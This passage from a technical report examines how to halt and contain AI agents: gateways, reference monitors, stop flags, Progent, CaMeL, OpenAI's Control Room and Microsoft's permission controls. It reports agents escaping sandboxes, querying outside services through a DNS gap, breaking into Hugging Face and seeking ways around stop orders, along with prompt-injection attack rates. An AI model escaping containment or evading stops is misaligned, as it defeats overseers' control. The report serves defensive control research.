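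The operating system can stop tools from bypassing the gate, even when the programmer forgot to route them through it. Khan put the tools in a restricted environment from which they could connect only to the gate, and tested two ways of doing this on Linux. One gives the tools a private network with no route to the outside. The other attaches a small filter to the system's networking functions, which rejects any destination except the gate. A forgotten payment tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it, so the programmer finds out. Payments have to leave from the gate's side of the boundary, which is also a sensible place to keep the bank key.

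Network restrictions don't cover effects that stay on the computer, such as a tool writing to a shared folder that another program reads and acts on. Khan therefore added a filter on system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. The filter stopped an unwrapped test tool from writing a file, opening a local connection or creating shared memory, all of which it could do without the filter. These controls don't protect against a tool that exploits a flaw in the operating system.

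OpenAI uses similar layers for its own research. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it trains frontier models in sandboxes that limit their privileges, inside virtual machines that separate them from the underlying computer, on clusters with no internet connection. These barriers are in place before anyone orders a stop, so they have no halt latency. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through them, and says the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing alone is not enough.

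In TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argues for putting the stop lower still, with real-time kill switches in the computing clusters. He says today's safety software assumes that the hardware is secure and that someone can unplug it. A hardware switch could still work after an agent had taken over the operating system, but it would do little about a payment already pending at the bank.

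### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has put its main stop for research at the inference service. OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced on 9 November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can cut off their model output. The jobs include training experiments, evaluations and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

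1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and links the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. The job's code attaches this identifier to every request for model output.
4. Before answering a request, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
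5. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped. The job's code keeps running.
6. The next time the job requests output, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI chose to have stop orders take effect at the inference engines because they are easier to control than the jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that many teams write the code for research jobs and change it often, while the inference layer has fewer and more uniform paths. After a stop order, a job can't get any more output from the engines, even if its code has an error or ignores the order.

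The refusal also applies to every engine and model the job uses, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Retry logic therefore can't get around the stop by switching models. The invoice company wouldn't get the same protection from a single provider, because its harness could switch to another provider's model.

OpenAI says a stop order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect and attributes the delay to a cache. Checking every request with the central service would create a lot of traffic, so the system stores recent permissions and reuses them. It can presumably keep using a stored permission after the stop order until that permission expires or is refreshed. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

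In the opening of OpenAI's announcement, the 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene, but in a more precise statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, they start when Control Room receives the instruction. The second version leaves out the time the decision takes to reach the system. A check before each request doesn't by itself interrupt an answer that an engine is already generating, so a firm maximum stopping time requires either short answers or a way to cut them off.

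If Control Room goes down, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers, so attacking the service is a poor way to keep a stopped job running. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already applied to research on frontier models at the launch and that OpenAI was to extend it to the remaining research within days. Because the rule also means that one fault in Control Room can halt research across the company, OpenAI built the service to survive failures in other systems.

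### The run that nobody stopped

An incident in September 2026 shows which delays such a system can remove. An agent in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS requests, which computers use to look up internet addresses, and used it to query an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI, quoted by NDTV, described "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

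Detection worked fairly well here, so the decision and the failed automatic stop took up most of the time. Thirty-five seconds is less than half a percent of two and a half hours. At the invoice agent's rate, an agent could make seven payments in 35 seconds and 1,800 in two and a half hours.

Control Room would probably have shortened the September run if a person or system had sent it a stop order. OpenAI's monitor, which is itself a model, can now send one directly if it rates the problem as serious enough. If it refers a doubtful case to a person instead, the same confusion could recur, and a faster stop mechanism would not resolve it. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's announcement cites the incident as an example of what the monitor detects but does not explicitly present Control Room as a response to the delay.

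Earlier detection could matter even more. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its newer monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. With that much warning, even a slow stop would have been in time. The test was favourable, though, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it ran the replay.

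Control Room stops output, but that alone does not complete a halt as this report uses the term. The job's code can still carry out tool calls received before the refusal, and programs the agent has started can keep running. Control Room also covers only inference that goes through OpenAI's research engines. According to The Insider, OpenAI continually searches for models started outside the system. Raj reports that for the models it serves to customers, OpenAI relies on separate procedures that take down a whole deployment.

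A narrower stop saves a lot of work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused frontier model inference in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then had to examine the workloads one by one before restoring them. With job identifiers, staff can stop only the job causing trouble and leave the others running.

All the performance figures are OpenAI's own. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the company has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have stopped a job. The design is sound in the most important respect here, because the stop does not depend on the model or on the job's code. The 35-second figure still needs to be tested under heavy load, since delays at the busiest site in the smart-home tests described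 earlier far exceeded the planned figure.

### Who may give the order

An enforcement point that accepts stop orders from anyone is also dangerous. *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) describes an agent that shut itself down at a stranger's request. The agent could identify the requester only by a display name, which anyone could change. The request arrived in the conversation, and the model determined whether to accept it.

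A better design sends the stop order to the gate through a separate channel and uses ordinary code to check where the order came from. The usual method is a message authentication code, which relies on a secret key shared by the operator's console and the gate. The console computes a short code from the order and the key, then sends the code with the order. The gate repeats the calculation and compares the results. Someone who copies the operator's name but lacks the key can't produce a valid code. The agent must not be able to read the key, or it could approve its own payments.

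Khan's gate can check human decisions in this way. In one test, an effect received no approval within the half-second time limit, so a small watchdog program sent an authenticated rejection. The gate refused the effect from then on, even when a valid approval arrived late. It also ignored an approval that lacked a valid code. Khan leaves each company to store and distribute the keys, and a real deployment could easily go wrong there.

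In Biyani and colleagues' study, the model itself checked the signature and could still decline to stop. Code that verifies an order and sets a flag does not depend on the model's decision. The harness can tell the model about the stop afterwards so that the model can report on unfinished work.

The company must also decide who should hold a key, which authentication does not settle. It makes sense to let more people stop the invoice agent than release its payments, because a false stop delays some payments, while a false approval can lose the money for good. Emergency stops on machines work this way, since anyone standing nearby can press them. The company could give every clerk a button that blocks new payments and does nothing else. In the *Agents of Chaos* case, the impostor would have caused only an interruption if the power to stop had not come with control over files and administrator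 rights.

Some stop orders will come from software, as they do at OpenAI. A monitor that can stop jobs needs its own key, so that the records distinguish its orders from those of people. The company can then also revoke that key if the monitor raises too many false alarms. An attacker might also trigger the monitor, for example by sending suspicious-looking invoices until it blocks all payments.

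A stop order also has to apply to something that persists when the agent restarts. Control Room stops a job by its identifier, and SoundGate cancels a run by its name. If the same code can register again and receive a new identifier, the stop lasts only until the next restart. An order to stop the invoice agent should therefore block the agent's permission to pay, whichever run the request comes from, until an authorised person lifts the order.

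## Authorising each tool call

Authorisation is the decision, made by software outside the model, whether a given agent may carry out a given action now. A gateway that can refuse payments needs it to determine which ones to refuse. Computer scientists set out the requirements for such software in the early 1970s, and a gateway that meets them can also halt an agent.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of those people was malicious and could run any program on it. The study recommended a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. It has to meet three conditions:

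- It must be tamper-proof, because a malicious program that can change the list can do anything.
- Programs must always go through it, a condition known as complete mediation. Any program that skips the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to be just as trustworthy.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

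Anderson found that commercial systems of the time failed these conditions. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that restriction switched off. GCOS III could not itself serve as the reference monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely.

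Similarly, the invoice agent's model can act only through the harness, but the harness is a large program that changes often. A small gateway between the harness and the tools is a better candidate. Khan's SoundGate comes close to meeting all three conditions. It runs as a separate program, the operating system can prevent tools from bypassing it, and it is small enough that Khan has proved properties of its logic.

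### Refusing everything

A gateway's policy is the set of rules it applies. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against such rules. The paper also defines the set of calls that a policy allows. When that set is empty, the agent cannot start any new effect through the gateway. An operator can therefore halt the invoice agent by changing the policy to allow no calls, without first finding out which run or invoice is at fault.

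This halt needs little extra machinery because the gateway already has to check every payment. Refusing a few payments every day also shows that the gateway can still block them, whereas an emergency stop that nobody has pressed for a year may have broken without anyone noticing.

Progent can combine a general policy, which applies to every task, with a policy for the current task. It checks the general policy first and uses the task policy only for calls that no general rule covers. To halt the agent, the operator therefore has to add general rules that explicitly forbid each tool. Deleting all the general rules would not halt it, because the task policy would then apply to every call. Emptying the task policy would not be enough either, because calls that the general policy allows would still run.

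By default, Progent answers a refused call with an error message that asks the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue the task. This makes sense after one bad request, but after a stop order it would encourage the agent to look for a way around the stop, which Li and colleagues found agents doing even without encouragement. Progent can instead end the run when it refuses a call, which is the better setting for a halt. For everyday refusals, an article published by O'Reilly suggests that the software end the run after, say, three proposals that break the rules.

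The power to halt is also a permission that someone has to grant. Anderson's sample table of what programs may do to one another already includes "block" and "stop". In Progent, a change to the task policy that only removes allowed calls takes effect immediately, while a change that adds any needs approval. Emptying the policy therefore never needs approval, but restarting the agent requires it, unless the company has made approval automatic.

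### A finite list of actions

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, apply the reference monitor to language models. They treat the model as an untrusted component that may suggest anything, and put a gate between it and the tools. An action passes through three phases:

1. Propose: the model selects an action from a fixed list and fills in its parameters.
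2. Decide: a program that contains no language model allows or denies the action. It takes account of the context, such as the user's identity and the sensitivity of the data involved.
3. Execute: if the program allows the action, a trusted adapter translates it into a real tool call. The model never writes that call itself.

Bhattarai and Vu call the list and its rules a Finite Action Calculus and write it as

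F = (A, T, P, σ)

For the invoice agent, the four parts could be:

- A, the action types: *read invoice*, *update supplier*, *pay* and *send confirmation*.
- T, the types of the parameters. A payment might take a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount in euros.
- P, the policy conditions, such as "the supplier is on the approved register" and "the amount is at most 1,000 euros".
- σ, the authorisation function, which takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns *allow* or *deny*.

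No sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is missing from A or that σ denies, provided the gate implements σ correctly and deterministically, contains no language model, and sees every action. Like Munirathinam's 120 stops out of 120, this guarantee follows almost directly from the construction. It is still useful because it gives a designer a list of premises to check.

The gate can also provide a deterministic halt if the context includes a stop flag and σ returns *deny* for every action while the flag is set. E is then the set of effects that pass through the gate, and L is the time the order takes to reach the gate plus the longest delay between an *allow* and the start of the action.

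Bhattarai and Vu also argue that training alone can't give this guarantee, because a model receives its instructions and the text of an invoice in a single stream, and an attacker can imitate any marker meant to separate them. They compare this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed that by sending commands and data separately. The argument for models is a proof sketch, and it establishes only that some attack has a non-zero chance of working, not how often attacks succeed. The gate doesn't depend on this argument, since it would work just as well around a model that no attacker could fool.

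Bhattarai and Vu report no measurements for their proposal, but they set targets, including a median decision time under 50 milliseconds, wrongful refusals below 5% and a loss in task success below 10%. The speed target looks easy to meet. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports decisions in a few millionths of a second from a working policy engine. Tests of similar defences show that the target for task success is much harder to meet.

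### Where the guarantee can fail

Suppose a programmer adds *run command* to the list of tools so that the agent can convert unusual file formats. The list is still finite and the guarantee still holds, but it now covers very little, because the gate receives a string of code and no program can work out in general what arbitrary code will do. Shell access also undermines the halt. A command that the gate allowed this morning may have started a script that pays a supplier every hour, and refusing further commands won't stop that script.

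Bhattarai and Vu exclude free-form execution and call the restriction a feature. This is reasonable for an agent that pays invoices, but it would rule out most coding agents. A compromise is to run the code in a restricted environment like Khan's, where the only exit is the gateway. If a script attempts a payment, the gateway then receives it as a separate call and can refuse it. The halt should also shut down the environment, since the script could otherwise keep changing files inside it.

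In spring 2026, attackers used Meta's AI-assisted support tool to take over Instagram accounts. People who are locked out can ask the tool to e-mail them a password-reset link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system should have checked that the e-mail address belonged to the account, but it didn't because of a bug in a separate code path. As a result, it sent the attackers reset links for other people's accounts.

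Meta maintains that the tool itself worked as intended. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached Through Its AI Support* cites press reports that attackers talked the chatbot into linking their addresses to accounts they did not own. The two versions differ on the chatbot's role, but in both, the software behind it failed to refuse the request. The O'Reilly article therefore treats the case as a missing authorisation check, and the letter supports that reading. A stricter model might have turned some attackers away, but ordinary code should have checked the address. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because a caller gets it to use authority on their behalf that they lack themselves.

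The Maine Attorney General's Office's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the total at 20,225 people. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that the true number may be lower, because the count may include owners who reset their own passwords. The attackers could not log in to accounts protected by two-factor authentication, a separate check that still worked.

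The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, 44 days later. That day, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding link that had come through the faulty path. If it had only disabled the tool, the links already in attackers' inboxes would still have worked.

A designer can prevent this kind of mistake by leaving the dangerous parameter out of the action. If *send reset link* takes only an account name and the adapter looks up the address on file, nobody can supply a different address. Similarly, the invoice agent's *pay* action takes a supplier number rather than a bank account number. This moves the risk to *update supplier*, since a forged invoice could contain an instruction to change the account on file. That action needs a stricter rule, perhaps a person's approval.

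**The policy can be wrong.** The guarantee covers whatever σ denies, even if σ denies the wrong things. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent: its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people easily get policies wrong. The problem is much smaller for a halt, because "deny everything" is the easiest policy to write correctly, but that policy still has to cover tools that programmers add later.

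If the agent can edit files on the computer that stores the policy or the stop flag, it may be able to change them. It may also be able to change the context that the authorisation gate relies on. For example, a rule that blocks payments to unapproved suppliers gives no protection if the agent can add a supplier to the approved register.

### Limits that depend on earlier calls

If the policy limits each payment to 1,000 euros, an agent can still spend 9,000 euros by making ten payments of 900 euros. A gateway that checks each call separately can't catch this, because every payment is within the limit.

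Tallam identifies this as a general weakness of companies' existing authorisation software, most of which decides each request independently. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send e-mail outside the company, but not to send the e-mail after reading the file. The O'Reilly article describes a problem that builds up over many requests, in which a customer service agent is allowed to offer discounts of up to 15% and offers nearly the maximum every time. Its suggested remedy is a program that computes the average discount over seven days and trips a circuit breaker when the average exceeds 14.5%.

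For the invoice agent, the gateway can keep a running total S of the day's payments and allow a new payment x only if

x ≤ 1,000 and S + x ≤ 5,000

Five payments of 900 euros bring the total to 4,500. The gateway refuses the sixth, because it would bring the total to 5,400.

This rule fails if the gateway updates S too late. The agent runs up to four calls at once. Suppose S is 3,600 and four payments of 900 arrive together. If the gateway adds a payment to S only after the bank confirms it, each check computes 3,600 + 900 = 4,500 and passes, and the day's total becomes 7,200 euros. The gateway therefore has to check the limit and add the payment to S in one step that no other call can interrupt. If the bank rejects the payment, the gateway can subtract it. If the outcome is unknown, the amount should stay in S.

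The total must also be kept per agent rather than per run, or a restart would reset it to zero. A limit that resets at midnight has a similar gap, since the agent could pay 4,500 euros just before midnight and 4,500 just after. A rolling 24-hour total avoids this.

A gateway that keeps state has to store the total safely and refuse payments if the total is lost, and the extra code makes the gateway harder to test completely. Anderson's third condition is a good reason to keep only a few simple totals in the gateway and leave more elaborate analysis to a separate monitor, which can send a stop order when it finds a problem.

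### Permissions that go out of date

The facts behind a decision can change before the action takes place. The O'Reilly article describes a model that acts on a snapshot of the world after prices have moved or a person has intervened. A permission that was correct when granted can also become outdated. Suppose the gateway approves a payment because the supplier is on the approved register. Five seconds later, a clerk discovers that the supplier is fraudulent and removes it. If the adapter then sends the payment, it acts on a permission that the gateway would no longer give.

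One remedy is to tie each permission to a version of the record. The gateway logs that it approved the payment based on version 7 of the supplier's record. Just before contacting the bank, the adapter checks the record again. If the record is now at version 8, the adapter discards the permission and requests a new decision. This second check is more important for a payment that waits overnight for a person's approval than for one that waits ten seconds.

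A small gap remains between the adapter's last check of the register and the payment leaving. For a change to the company's own database, the designer can close the gap by making the check and the change a single transaction, so that either both happen or neither does. This isn't possible for a payment, because the register is in the company's database and the money is at the bank.

Stale permissions also delay a halt. Suppose permissions are valid for 30 seconds and a stop order takes one second to reach the gateway. A payment that the gateway approved just before the order arrived could still start 31 seconds after the operator gave the order. If the adapter checks the stop flag immediately before contacting the bank, this delay falls to about one second. Cached permissions delay a stop in OpenAI's Control Room in the same way.

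### Keeping untrusted data away from authority

The rules described so far check the contents of a call, not who chose them. If a forged invoice leads the agent to pay an approved supplier 900 euros that the company doesn't owe, the call looks like any other payment. Text planted to steer an agent this way is called a prompt injection. Several research groups have tried to build agents in which outside text can supply information but cannot determine what the agent does.

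CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in March 2025, divides the work between two models. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains, a planner never sees the results of tool calls, while a second, quarantined model reads them but makes no decisions. In the invoice company, the planner would see only the clerk's request to pay the invoices in a folder. It would plan to read each invoice, extract the supplier and the amount, look up the account and pay. The quarantined model would then fill in the supplier and the amount. An instruction in an invoice to make a second payment can't add a step, because the planner never reads it.

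The invoice can still contain a false amount. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data rather than instructions, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated e-mail, banking, travel and office tasks. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% of the time when CaMeL only separated the two models. Rules about where data may go reduced the rate to 23.1%. Only the strictest setting reduced it to zero. That setting also tracks indirect influence, such as a plan that pays an invoice sooner if it is marked urgent. According to the study, complete policies are much harder to define in real use than in a benchmark.

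Progent, from April 2025, restricts an agent's tool calls without changing the agent's structure. A language model writes a policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. Each rule in the policy names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Progent checks every call against the rules that forbid calls, then against those that allow them, and blocks the call if no rule matches.

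As the agent learns more, the language model proposes changes to the policy. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. The first policy only allows the agent to search for that e-mail. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the chat service Slack, so the agent needs approval to use more tools. Another e-mail contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction leads the language model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding, that rule also needs approval.

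A conventional program called an SMT solver, which checks logical formulas, decides whether a change needs approval. It tests whether

allowed(new policy) ⊆ allowed(old policy)

meaning that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one would allow. If so, the change takes effect automatically. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval.

In Shi and colleagues' main tests, which used GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The tests simulated a careless user who approved every change, so they show that GPT-4o wrote good policies but not that the approval step works. Progent also doesn't address harmful text in the agent's answers, or attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as a falsely inflated invoice from a real supplier.

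### Tasks lost to the defences

A defence that refuses too much stops the agent from doing its job. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on AgentDojo using five models, including two later systems, DRIFT and ROPE, among the defences. DRIFT limits the agent to a plan derived from the user's request and uses a language model to look for conflicting instructions. ROPE tracks where data comes from and accepts a sensitive argument only if its value can be traced to the user. The table shows how each defence affected the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

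| Defence | Change in tasks completed, compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| CaMeL | The largest loss of all ten defences on four of the five models |
| DRIFT | 18 percentage points lower with GPT-4o-mini; from 70.2% to 45.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Progent | Up to 7 points lower |
| ROPE | Up to 7 points lower |

CaMeL was also the most effective defence overall, so its losses came with stronger protection. ROPE achieved low attack rates with a much smaller loss, which is encouraging. However, *AutoDojo* shares several authors with ROPE and DRIFT, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

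These results supersede the early figures. Shi and colleagues reported that Progent maintained the agent's usefulness, but Ma and colleagues found a modest loss. The early attack rates also came from fixed, hand-written injections. When Ma and colleagues adapted the injections to the defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 7.7% of the time with Progent and 52.4% without any defence. These rates aren't directly comparable with Progent's earlier 1.0% because the model was different. Fixed attacks have also become a poor test of newer models, since they succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence.

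A further problem is that some early figures for tasks completed during an attack understate what a defended agent can do. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found AgentDojo tasks in which the injection overwrites information that the agent needs. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker's text has replaced the bill's contents. No agent could complete that task, however good its defence.

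The risk of a successful attack also depends on how much a task leaves to outside text. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of tasks where the user let outside text determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list", compared with 64% and 43% for the two more specific kinds of task. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind. For Progent and DRIFT, this is partly because their policies for the vaguest tasks often allow the agent only to read. That restriction prevents many attacks, but it also prevents the agent from completing tasks that require more than reading.

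The invoice agent falls in between. The company decides that the agent should pay, but the amount comes from the invoice. A rule like ROPE's could require account numbers to come from the company's register, which would stop a common kind of fraud. It could require the amount to come from the company only if the agent had a purchase order to compare with the invoice. The company will still need to be able to halt the agent, though it will probably do so less often.

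### Moving policy out of application code

A company with twenty agents may have twenty sets of rules, some in prompts and others in the code of different frameworks. Microsoft published its Agent Control Specification in 2026 to put such rules in one place. A team writes a manifest, a file that specifies which policy applies at which point in the agent's work, and can use the same manifest with different frameworks and programming languages.

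The specification defines eight points at which software can consult a policy: when the agent starts, when input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before the final output, and when the agent shuts down. The policy can allow the action, allow it with a warning, deny it or escalate it. If the policy or its evidence can't be processed, the specification's rules for failing closed apply.

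Microsoft's example is an e-mail agent that must not write to people outside the company. The manifest sets a policy to run before each tool call and marks the e-mail tool as internal. When the agent tries to write to an outside address, the policy receives the tool's name and arguments and returns *deny*. Python and JavaScript programs that load the same manifest get the same decision.

A shared policy of this kind would make it easier to halt many agents at once. One rule, "deny every tool call while the stop flag is set", could cover all twenty agents, and a security team could read and test it without looking at any agent's code. The rule should depend only on the flag, because the specification also lets policies use evidence from language models acting as judges, and a halt that depended on a model's output would no longer be deterministic.

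Unlike the gateway with a running total, the specification keeps no memory between decisions. The program that runs the agent, called the host, has to pass in a snapshot of everything the policy needs, such as earlier tool calls and approvals. Tallam objects to this approach in general, arguing that feeding session history into software designed for independent decisions leads to errors and slows it down. For example, if the host takes snapshots for all four simultaneous payments before it updates the total, the policy will allow all four. To prevent this, a company that uses the specification would have to reserve the money in the host, or in a gateway behind it.

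The host also carries out the verdict. Microsoft's software connects to the checkpoints that each framework already provides, so complete mediation depends on whether the framework sends every call through them. Khan's tests of six frameworks give some reason to doubt that frameworks do this. The specification is still in beta, and Microsoft's announcement includes no measurements from deployed agents.

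A central policy can halt agents only as fast as it reaches them. In Microsoft's example, each host loads its policy from a local folder. If an operator changes the central copy, each host follows the old rules until it loads the new ones, and that delay is part of the halt latency. A stop flag that each host reads before every tool call would avoid this delay, provided that a host refuses the call when it cannot read the flag.

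## Limiting the task, the credentials and the sub-agents

A gateway judges each call as it arrives. A designer can also decide in advance what a task will need and withhold everything else. The scope of a task is the set of explicit limits on what the agent may use to carry it out. For the invoice agent, it might look like this:

| Limit | Value for the invoice agent | Where the company enforces it |
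|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read invoice, update supplier, pay, send confirmation | Gateway |
| Data | Today's folder of invoices and the supplier register | Database and file accounts |
| Destinations | The bank and the company's mail server | Network rules |
| Money | 1,000 euros per payment, 60 payments in any hour | Gateway, and the bank if it offers limits on a key |
| Steps | 20 model requests per invoice | The company's program between the harness and the inference service |
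| Time | Until 6 p.m. today | Expiry time of the keys |
| Delegation | One sub-agent, which may not start others | The service that issues the keys |

### Limits in the prompt and limits in the credentials

The company could instead write all seven limits into the agent's instructions in a minute, without the bank's help. But instructions only make some outputs less likely, and a deterministic halt has to hold for all of them. If only the prompt keeps the agent away from payroll, an operator who stops the agent must still make sure that no wage payments go out. The operator can skip this step if the agent's credentials don't give it access to the payroll system.

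The difference is largest when an agent uses a person's account. Suppose the invoice agent logs in as the clerk, who can also open payroll, the personnel files and the company's contracts. A halt then has to cover all of these systems, and blocking the account locks out the clerk just when the company needs someone to sort out the payments. If the agent instead has its own identity and separate keys for the bank, the database and the mail server, the operator has to revoke only those three keys. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrow roles can read or change sensitive data it was not meant to touch.

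A separate key can still be too broad. OAuth is the common standard for letting a program act on someone's account with a web service. *PAuth*, a Microsoft Research publication, criticises it for granting agents broad permissions that don't match the tasks users describe. A bank might offer a permission to "make payments" when the clerk only wants the agent to pay the forty invoices in today's folder. The company's gateway then has to enforce the narrower limit, and a tool that bypasses the gateway can do everything the key allows.

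Limits on volume reduce the damage an agent can do before anyone notices a fault. In the earlier example, the agent started 396 payments before the stop order. If the company normally receives about 50 invoices an hour, a limit of 60 payments in any hour would rarely interfere with normal work, and it would have cut the 396 payments to at most 60.

### Autonomy and agency

How tightly an agent should be limited depends partly on how closely people supervise it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats supervision and limits as two axes of one design. Autonomy is how much the agent does without human involvement, and agency is what it can perceive and affect. Each axis has five levels, and the autonomy levels come from earlier work by Feng and colleagues.

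| Level | Autonomy: what the person does | Agency: what the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commands each sub-task | Reason about text it receives |
| 2 | Works back and forth with the agent | Use safe local tools |
| 3 | Confirms the direction of the agent's plan | Read outside sources |
| 4 | Approves consequential actions | Make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
| 5 | Monitors and can intervene | Make outside changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

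Safin and Balta consider an agent workable if it is high on one axis and low on the other. For example, an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings can run almost unsupervised, while one that updates official records can work if a person triggers each step. An agent that is high on both axes is the hardest to deploy, because people have less opportunity to correct its errors. The invoice agent is at level 5 on both. The framework doesn't establish whether 1,000 euros is the right limit for the company. Safin and Balta sketch curves of equally workable combinations but say they assume no formal relationship.

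The agency level also indicates roughly how much a halt must cover. At level 2, it only has to cover the agent's own computer. At level 3, it must also cover requests to outside sources, because even a request to read something can carry data out. For example, an OpenAI agent used DNS requests to query an outside chatbot.

Two of Safin and Balta's tactics for controlling agency act on the agent's tools. One of them, tool provisioning, means choosing which tools the agent has, including by taking tools away. Removing the payment tool during a run would halt payments, provided the harness also refuses calls to it. If the harness only deletes the tool's description from the model's input, a call the model has already made can still go through.

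Tool fencing restricts what a tool can do without removing it. A fence can limit the tool's targets, such as which folders a search tool may open, or the values in a call, such as the amount of a payment. The tool's own code rejects anything outside the fence, so the restriction doesn't depend on the model. A gateway is still a better place for the stop flag that halts the agent, because with fences alone a programmer would have to add the flag to every tool and remember to add it to each new one.

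In one of their worked examples, an agent at a public-sector organisation has to classify incoming PDFs, e-mails and receipts, summarise each one and e-mail it to the responsible unit. The designers gave the agent two tools that the existing system lacked, one to extract text from documents and one to send e-mail. They restricted its connection to the document system so that it could read case records but make no changes outside its classification and dispatch work.

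The design at first required an expert to confirm every item before the agent sent it. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers dropped this check from the production system. The agent now refers an item to an expert only when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. This change moved the system to autonomy level 5 for clear cases and kept it at level 4 for doubtful ones.

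Safin and Balta classify the e-mails as reversible, at agency level 4, partly because the human recipients can catch a misdirected item. That is reasonable inside one organisation. But a disclosure can't be undone once the recipient has read the document, and a supplier who has read the invoice agent's confirmation may already have shipped the goods. A designer deciding what a halt must prevent should probably count e-mails to outsiders as level 5.

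### Dynamic Permissions

A fixed set of keys has to cover everything the agent does in a day, so it is too broad for most of the individual tasks. Microsoft wants to grant permissions task by task. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, announced a feature called Dynamic Permissions on 19 October 2026, along with other controls for agents inside companies. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) and Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* describe how it works:

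1. The agent receives its own identity, separate from that of the employee who uses it.
2. It starts with no standing permissions.
3. For an approved task, it receives only the access that the task needs, and never more than the employee has.
4. Actions with a greater impact can require verified approval from a person.
5. The permissions shrink or expire as the task changes or ends, while the employee's own access stays the same.

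Clubic gives the example of an agent that analyses accounting documents, which does not need all the permissions of the employee using it. Similarly, the invoice agent could receive permission to pay when the clerk hands it a folder of invoices, and lose that permission when the folder is empty. Anyone halting the agent between folders would then have very little to revoke.

A companion feature changes an agent's permissions when its behaviour looks risky. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026), the feature can block writing but allow reading, restrict which resources the agent can reach, or require human approval. If the risk is high, it can isolate the agent's environment or stop the agent. Blocking only writes would suit an invoice agent that has started behaving oddly, because the agent could still look up which payments went through. If someone may have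 tampered with its instructions, the company should block reading too, since the agent could be collecting data for the attacker.

The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* quotes a Microsoft executive as writing that frontier models "cannot be trusted", so the company puts its controls outside them. But it also uses other AI agents, called Guardian Agents, to investigate changes in risk and recommend or apply restrictions. A model may therefore decide when to restrict an agent, even if conventional software enforces the restriction. The halt can still be deterministic, because the definition applies only from the stop order onwards, but nobody can guarantee that a Guardian Agent will give that order. A company would also need to know how quickly a withdrawn permission stops working everywhere.
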